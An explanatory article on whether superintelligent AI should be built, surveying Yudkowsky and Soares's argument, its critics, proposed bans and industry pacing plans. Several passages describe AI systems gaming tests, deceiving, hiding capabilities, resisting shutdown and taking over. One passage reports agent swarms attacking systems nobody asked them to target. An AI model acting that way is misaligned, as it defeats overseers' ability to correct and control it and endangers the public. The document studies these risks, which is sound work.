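# Whether superintelligent AI should be built, and what safeguards have been proposed

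## What superintelligence means and why building it is in question

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including mathematics, engineering, persuasion, planning and political judgment. No company has yet publicly shown such a system, but several of the largest AI companies intend to build one. Since 2023, scientists, legislators and, later, the heads of some of those companies have questioned whether anyone should build it, or at least whether anyone should do so at the present speed.

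### Definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

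The first half of that argument is true by definition, but the explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, which a definition can't establish. Good also misjudged the timing. In a passage that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993), Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

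The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition that most people now use. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, counting wisdom, social skill and scientific originality among them, and forecast superhuman AI within the first third of this century. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom restated the definition as an intellect whose thinking far outperforms that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions concern only performance, so a system could meet them without being conscious, resembling a brain or wanting anything in the way a person does. A chess program meets neither definition because it outperforms people only at chess.

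Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Companies define the term differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires AI to do better than humans rather than match them.

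The distance from AGI to superintelligence may be short. Good argued that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", though the factor of two was a guess. A better reason to expect a small gap is that AGI would be software, so a company with one skilled digital worker could run thousands of copies of it at high speed. In his 2014 book, Bostrom allows a system to qualify as superintelligent through speed (it thinks as people do, but much faster), numbers (many lesser minds together outperform any human organization) or the quality of its thinking. By that definition, a large enough group of AGIs might be superintelligent even if none of them were cleverer than a good engineer.

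AI at the end of 2026 is hard to place on this scale because its abilities are so uneven. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted, with a machine-checked proof, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Many other results in computer science had relied on the conjecture. A few months earlier, a single engineer supervising an AI model translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days (Jarred Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). A computer can check the results of both tasks. Bostrom's definition also includes wisdom and social skill, which are much harder to check, so there is little record of what AI can do in those areas.

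OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Later that year, Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### How developers train a model, and what alignment is

The leading AI models are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a reply. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Engineers set the numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. Training has two main stages.

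In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. A model that predicts well across science, law, fiction and computer code has learned a great deal about all of them.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering a user's question, and people or other software score the attempts. The procedure then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Developers use this stage to make models better at long tasks and to shape how they behave.

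Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers shape a model's behavior indirectly, by choosing the text it trains on and how its outputs are scored. A score is only a proxy for what they want. If a model can earn full marks on a programming task by tampering with the test, training will reward tampering as readily as honest work, and a developer who looks only at scores will not see the difference.

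Developers also cannot simply read a model's goals from its numbers. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book, concluded from this opacity that such systems can never be "truly and verifiably" safe. Opacity alone does not justify that conclusion, since engineers test and monitor many things they cannot fully explain. But it does mean that evidence of safety has to come largely from watching what a model does, and that evidence could be harder to interpret if the model outthinks its testers.

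Recursive self-improvement, the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, is a process in which AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which then does the next round. It matters for alignment because people would have less time to examine each generation before the next arrived, and because any flaw in one generation's goals could carry over into the models it helps build.

### Two separate worries

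Objections to building superintelligence rest on two fears that people often confuse in public debate. One is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The other is displacement. AI that does everything better than people might leave them without work, influence or power, even if it never disobeys.

Turing had already separated loss of control from the humbling of our species in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he considered keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which addresses loss of control, but added that even then people should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

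Good had both fears too. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he predicted that once machines could design better machines, people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Three years later, in a book chapter that Barrat quotes, he expected unemployment "owing to the efficiency of low-grade robots" and thought the machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble their existence had caused.

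Loss of control and displacement need different remedies. If researchers solved alignment completely, so that every AI system did exactly what its owner intended, loss of control would no longer be a concern. But displacement might get worse, because the owners would no longer need the cooperation of workers, soldiers or officials. If governments instead found a way to share the wealth and keep political power with citizens, that would not protect anyone from a system that had escaped human control. An argument that superintelligence is safe to build therefore has to address both fears, and much of the reassurance offered so far addresses only one.

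### How the question reached the companies

In his 1965 paper, Good argued for building an ultraintelligent machine soon. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good had in mind the nuclear arms race and other problems that seemed too hard for unaided people. The paper's best-known line is that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Barrat points out that people who repeat the line tend to omit its ending, which adds a condition: the machine must be "docile enough" to explain how people can control it. Good did not claim to know how to control it himself.

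By 1998 Good had changed position. In a short autobiographical note, written for an award ceremony but never read aloud there, Good suspected that "survival" in that opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". Barrat, who obtained the note from Good's longtime assistant, reports that Good's reason was international competition, which would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The passage is only a few playful lines in the third person, so it is weak evidence of Good's detailed views. Many people who now doubt that a pause could work also cite international competition.

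For the next fifteen years, few people besides philosophers and a small group of researchers discussed the subject. Bostrom's 2014 book brought it to a much wider audience. In it, he argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to pursue whatever goals it had.

The first large public demand to pause the training of more powerful AI came on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, laboratories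 and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories wanted other AI development to continue.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The text raises both fears, asking whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization" and whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

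No leading laboratory paused, and within months Musk had announced a new AI company, xAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had declined to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers on the social effects of AI objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm that companies were already doing. The proposal was also hard to apply because there was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and the pause would have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made the systems safer.

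Later proposals tried to fix this. In October 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

In 2026, heads of AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. By September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) referred in passing to "industry and government calls for a pause" on the most advanced development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since urged leaders not to permit a "handover" of society to AI. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. This wording does not rule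 out self-improvement under constraints or systems that are only somewhat smarter than people, so a company that makes such a warning can continue to build both.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

Since late September 2026, the word has had a second, much broader meaning in the United States, as a name for AI in general. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then put two replacements to an online vote. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Technology executives signed an accord at the same time. Some coverage treated the two as one document, but *Trump signs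 executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) makes clear that they are separate.

Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the rule covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The law's reach also stays the same, because the order adopts the definition of AI already in federal law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition includes spam filters, so the US executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" now includes them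 too.

The administration's reason for the new name is that the old one no longer fits the technology. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. This argument has some merit for the strongest models, but the order applies the new name to the weakest ones too.

The definition may still change. Trump gave the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Giella, writing on December 6, still defines the new term using the old statutory wording.

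Usage in the meantime is mixed. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative on AI supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted that Congress would also keep that term and reserve "SI" for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that has reached or is close to superintelligence in the older sense.

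Spelling is a rough guide to which meaning is intended, since the industry generally writes "superintelligence" and the government writes "Super Intelligence." The people who want to prohibit or slow its development mean the one-word kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence six days before Trump signed the order. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover nearly all the AI in use, whereas in Bostrom's sense it would cover a system that no one has yet shown to exist. If Congress writes "Super Intelligence" into the statutes as the new name for AI, a later law against superintelligence will have to define the term itself or use a different one.

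## The case for prohibiting it

The best-known argument for prohibition is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to halt large-scale AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon came to think that building one would be a disaster. Soares is MIRI's president. The institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

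The argument has four premises:

1. Developers grow AI by training it and do not design it.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals that its developers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would prevail over people.
4. People could not correct a first failure.

### Grown, not designed

Few people dispute the first premise as a description of how companies make AI. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts modern AI with "traditional handcrafted software". A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines and rewrite them, but nobody can find and edit a neural network's goals that way.

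Critics deny that AI is dangerous because it is grown rather than programmed by hand. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), points out that today's models grow out of human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, their motives have not looked alien. They flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps people coming back. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky already expected disaster in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, so growing AI cannot be the source of the danger.

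Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, since developers trained it to imitate people and then to be a pleasant product. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond that this reasoning could explain away any good behavior. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody believes without specific evidence. They have a stake in the debate because they published the essay through Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

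The cookie example helps Yudkowsky and Soares less than they suggest. People trust the colleague because they know a lot about how human beings behave, including when nobody is watching, and they don't know this about powerful neural networks. Still, opacity only makes an AI's goals uncertain. To show that the goals would be bad, Yudkowsky and Soares need a claim about training.

### Training and the analogy with evolution

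Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but people evolved to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food and sex, rather than descendants above all else. Once they had the means, people invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. A model trained to delight its users may end up wanting something that merely accompanied delighted users during training, and a powerful model might pursue it in a form no user would recognize.

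*IABIED Book Review*, a comparison of the arguments for and against the book, describes a small 2022 study that shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got it. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned identical scores during training, so the AI could not learn from the scores which one the researchers meant. Placing the coins at random during training helps, but developers have to notice the ambiguity first.

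Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is closer to the way a child learns, and upbringing has fairly predictable results. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably consider it immoral too.

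*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers, to dog breeding. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose the training text and the scoring. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humanity with better owners.

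The first of two answers from the book's defenders is that a common way of training chatbots resembles evolution after all. *IABIED Book Review* explains that developers first build a scoring program from people's judgments about which of two replies is better, then train the chatbot to score well. The chatbot learns from a fixed stand-in for human judgment, just as an animal learns from pleasures and pains set by its genes.

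Their other answer is that the analogy was meant only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. The pessimism rests on the further claim that some complications will appear only after an AI has gained options it never had in training, reflected on its own goals, or built successors. The book grants that if every complication showed up early and had an easy fix, its message would be that everyone dies "if any fool builds it".

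The argument is weakest on those further claims. Training instilled a wrong goal in the coin experiment, and selection instilled a roughly right one in dogs, but neither the AI nor the dogs became more powerful than their trainers. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call an AI's eventual preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". One reason MIRI's supporters give is that goals compatible with human flourishing are a tiny fraction of all possible goals.

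Counting possibilities is a poor guide, though. By the same reasoning, a large neural network should memorize its training examples and fail on new ones, because networks that do so vastly outnumber those that learn the general pattern. In practice, training regularly produces networks that learn the pattern.

Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that training is unreliable, but much weaker grounds for saying that it will almost certainly fail. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings look human rather than alien. That is only mildly reassuring, because people with unchecked power have often been dangerous too.

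### Why an AI with other goals would prevail

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. People can withhold resources from an AI or switch it off, so an AI that competently pursued some other goal would have reason to remove their power over it, even without malice. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* adds that a superintelligent adversary would not reveal its abilities or intentions, and would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively.

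One objection is that the AI might not want anything. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to have wants, although its author later conceded that an experiment by the AI company Anthropic suggests this may be starting to happen. MIRI answers that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that companies are trying to build AI that does this because it is useful. This is convincing as far as behavior goes, because a system that spends weeks finding ways around obstacles will be hard to stop whether or not it has anything like a desire.

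Transformer's *Book Review* raises a different doubt, noting that humans dominate monkeys yet keep them around. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss several such hopes, including that an AI might trade with people, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. They reply that a future full of flourishing people would not be the most efficient way to serve an alien purpose.

The comparison with monkeys offers little reassurance in any case. More than half of all primate species are at risk of extinction, mostly because people use their forests for other purposes, and the surviving primates live where people let them. Even if the comparison casts doubt on the risk of human extinction, it doesn't address the risk that people would lose control.

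Rival AIs might also hold one another in check. Collier thinks the book's conclusions depend on a single AI that no other system could monitor or counter. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), the MIRI researcher Max Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for a day when they could win. For that to happen, the AIs would have to find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people. They might find it easier if they all wanted things that people would refuse, but the passage does not show that they would.

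### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when it could do both. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the "before" period, but need them to work on the first attempt in the "after" period. They compare this to launching a space probe, since engineers often can't repair a fault that ground tests missed once the probe is out of reach.

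Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and fix them, as OpenAI did with successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Collier argues that "one try" makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and complains that the book devotes just two sentences of its introduction to why this would happen.

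Harms replies that slow progress gives people more time but does not give them more than one try. If astronomers found a killer asteroid too late for more than one mission, earlier spaceflight would help, but that one mission would still have to succeed. A failed takeover attempt by an AI would teach researchers something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Weak systems might also behave well simply because scheming would not work. Harms adds that in the book's own takeover story, the AI cannot improve itself much until people have already lost.

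Neither side expects people to get a second chance against a superintelligence that has taken over, but they disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. Harms describes the MIRI view as being that present safety work is insufficient rather than irrelevant. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that, since researchers may have help from AI of roughly human ability and may find ways to buy time. Harms mainly answers that the problem is very hard and that society is handling it badly. That is a good reason to worry, but it does not justify being 90% sure.

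### The case from a one-in-ten chance

A much lower probability of catastrophe may be enough to justify prohibition. A reader who accepts that AI is grown can estimate the probability of each of the other three premises, assuming the earlier ones hold. These estimates must average about 97% to give a 90% chance of catastrophe, but only about 46% to give a 10% chance. Someone who finds each disputed step slightly less likely than not should therefore expect roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built this way, and more if catastrophe could come about in other ways.

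Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue that even this level of risk would be unacceptable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which introduces a draft treaty, they compare it with the risk of nuclear accidents, against which society requires strict precautions even though such accidents are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting later generations. Waiting too long is also easier to correct than building too early, because people could still build superintelligence later but could not undo extinction.

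MacAskill accepts much of this but does not support a ban as the central aim. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favors an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, combining many technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI's self-improvement. He says he knows of nobody who believes both that the chance of ruin is 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close to this position, but their institute's leadership thinks the danger is far greater than 10%.

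MacAskill has found a gap in the case for prohibition. A 10% risk justifies very large efforts, but it justifies prohibition only if prohibition reduces the risk by more than the alternatives do, and by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the US lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and opening some paths to authoritarian rule.

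MacAskill also worries about discouragement. He describes failing to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety, because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI and thought that would never happen.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose post MacAskill was answering, puts the burden of proof on those who would go ahead. Having everyone race to build superintelligence turns out well only if several hopeful assumptions are all true, and Bensinger finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that they are. This is a strong argument against racing, and most of the objections to the book don't undermine it. It is a weaker argument for prohibition over slow progress with strict checks, because slow progress might also reduce the risk.

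### Why no state would gain

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the defence think tank RUSI, that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that "no one can control". He says such a technology would take away every state's sovereignty, including that of the state that built it. He concludes that all governments should, in principle, be able to agree on a ban.

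Browne, who worked on nuclear disarmament for much of his career, thinks superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in two ways. First, a nuclear weapon is a tool that cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being shut down. Second, nobody has made a calculation for superintelligence comparable to the one scientists made before the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of them feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says that leading scientists see no technical means of controlling superintelligence.

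If every government believed that superintelligence could not be controlled, none would be tempted to cheat on a ban, because winning the race would mean losing power to the machine. But this argument fails for any government that thinks it could keep control, because it would see superintelligence as the greatest prize available. Its rivals would then have reason to fear both a superintelligence it controlled and one it did not. Agreement therefore depends on persuading governments that control is impossible, a technical claim that is still in dispute.

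Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition for a global ban. A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Browne was one of more than 800 prominent early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute launched it on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day. The statement is a single sentence. It begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and adds that the prohibition should be "not lifted before there is" agreement of two kinds:

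1. from scientists, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. from the public, "strong public buy-in"

The conditions only partly match the two fears about superintelligence. Scientists could agree that a system was controllable even if it would put most people out of work, so protection against job loss depends mainly on the public withholding its support.

The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed, as did the papal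 adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The number of signatures has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The institute has used two definitions of what it wants to prohibit, and lawmakers would have to choose one. The text beside the statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning. The announcement's wording is "most cognitive tasks", which would cover weaker systems.

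### Whether a conditional ban would be permanent

A skeptic might object that the signatories are in effect asking for a permanent ban, because nobody could ever meet the conditions. The wording partly supports this objection, since it doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, how much public support is enough, or when the ban would be reviewed. The conditions may also be circular. Scientists would want evidence from systems close to superintelligence before they called it safe, but a broad ban might prevent anyone from building those systems.

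The signatories disagree about whether the ban should ever end. Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio speaks of what researchers must do to advance toward superintelligence safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the text the same way, titling a post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, considers superintelligence "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. For anyone who believes that, no evidence could satisfy the first condition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary, and would still hold that view if it became safe.

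One earlier scientific moratorium was soon lifted, while a ban on whaling has lasted for decades. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. The following year a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and promised to reassess the decision by 1990, but the ban is still in force. Lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, and many member countries oppose whaling no matter how many whales scientists conclude there are. A ban on superintelligence could last in the same way if many of the people deciding whether to lift it shared Fry's or Moore's view.

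The objection therefore misstates what the signatories ask for, though it may prove right about the result. Scher and colleagues expect the halt they propose to last "potentially decades", which for today's companies and investors would be little different from a permanent one.

Legislators could make the conditions easier to test by naming a scientific body, stating what evidence it must consider and requiring regular votes on renewal. They could also leave room for safety research on less capable systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest one element of such a test. Whoever decides to deploy an AI system would have to set out the evidence for its safety, admit what they do not understand, and show that they can explain and challenge the reasoning. They tried the method on paper,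 using Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as one of two cases, but not yet on a decision-maker. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, faces the same problem of turning a general demand into legal tests.

### What supporters would build instead

Most supporters of prohibition want to keep other kinds of AI. In its announcement, the institute calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Harms says people could keep using ChatGPT and working out how to fit it into the economy, and that MIRI favors exempting medical AI if it has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". Bengio is working on a design he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

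Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes where to draw the line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy (how far it acts without supervision), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it does them). He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, but would prevent developers from combining high levels of all three. Under this rule, a program that predicts protein shapes could be highly intelligent because it does nothing else. A self-driving car could act by itself because it only drives, and a general assistant could know a great deal as long as a person approves what it does.

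Aguirre argues that a system with all three properties could replace people across most kinds of work and would be the hardest to control, while a system that lacks one of them still depends on people for something. To enforce this limit, he proposes capping the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and making legal liability much stricter for developers whose systems combine all three.

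Aguirre wants to prevent AGI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even if it falls short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues likewise want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because further advances might then come too quickly to stop. If they are right about the speed, a ban that applied only to superintelligence would come too late.

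Autonomy is the hardest property to limit. Users can turn a general assistant into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it run, without retraining the model. Companies also have strong reasons to sell such agents. The engineer who translated a large program in 11 days could do so because the AI did most of the job without waiting for approval at each step. Under Aguirre's proposal, a regulator would have to decide how much autonomy to allow at each level of ability.

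## The case for building it slowly, with checks

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Its supporters accept much of the case for prohibition, including that AI companies are moving too fast and that competition discourages any one of them from slowing down alone. In the second half of 2026, many people who build frontier models came to support pacing, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

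### What the companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them have now signed. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down first, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

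The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The statement asked for a way to slow AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet or propose any limit on what companies may build. People who thought the present speed was fine could therefore sign it, which probably helped it attract so many names. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

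The statement also doesn't define "pace". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A regulator could apply that definition after choosing the levels and a way to measure them.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for a slowdown in AI development. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes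 that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023. But a pause in 2023 could still have been useful, because the letter's signatories also wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits. Neither required more capable models, and Amodei now asks for both.

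Two developments changed Amodei's mind, and one was the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later found evidence of this at his own company, Anthropic. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

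The other development was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

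### Why he would not stop

Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

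Most of Amodei's argument depends on his belief that AI can be built safely, since neither the benefits nor a lead over authoritarian states would be worth much if a superintelligence escaped control. In his view, the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small".

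In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The dispute is about much stronger systems, and the same dispute divides Yudkowsky and Soares from their critics. An extra year or two of studying today's models could be very valuable if the lessons carry over to those systems, but otherwise pacing would mostly postpone the danger.

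### Three steps

Amodei's September plan has three steps, each of which needs more cooperation than the one before:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

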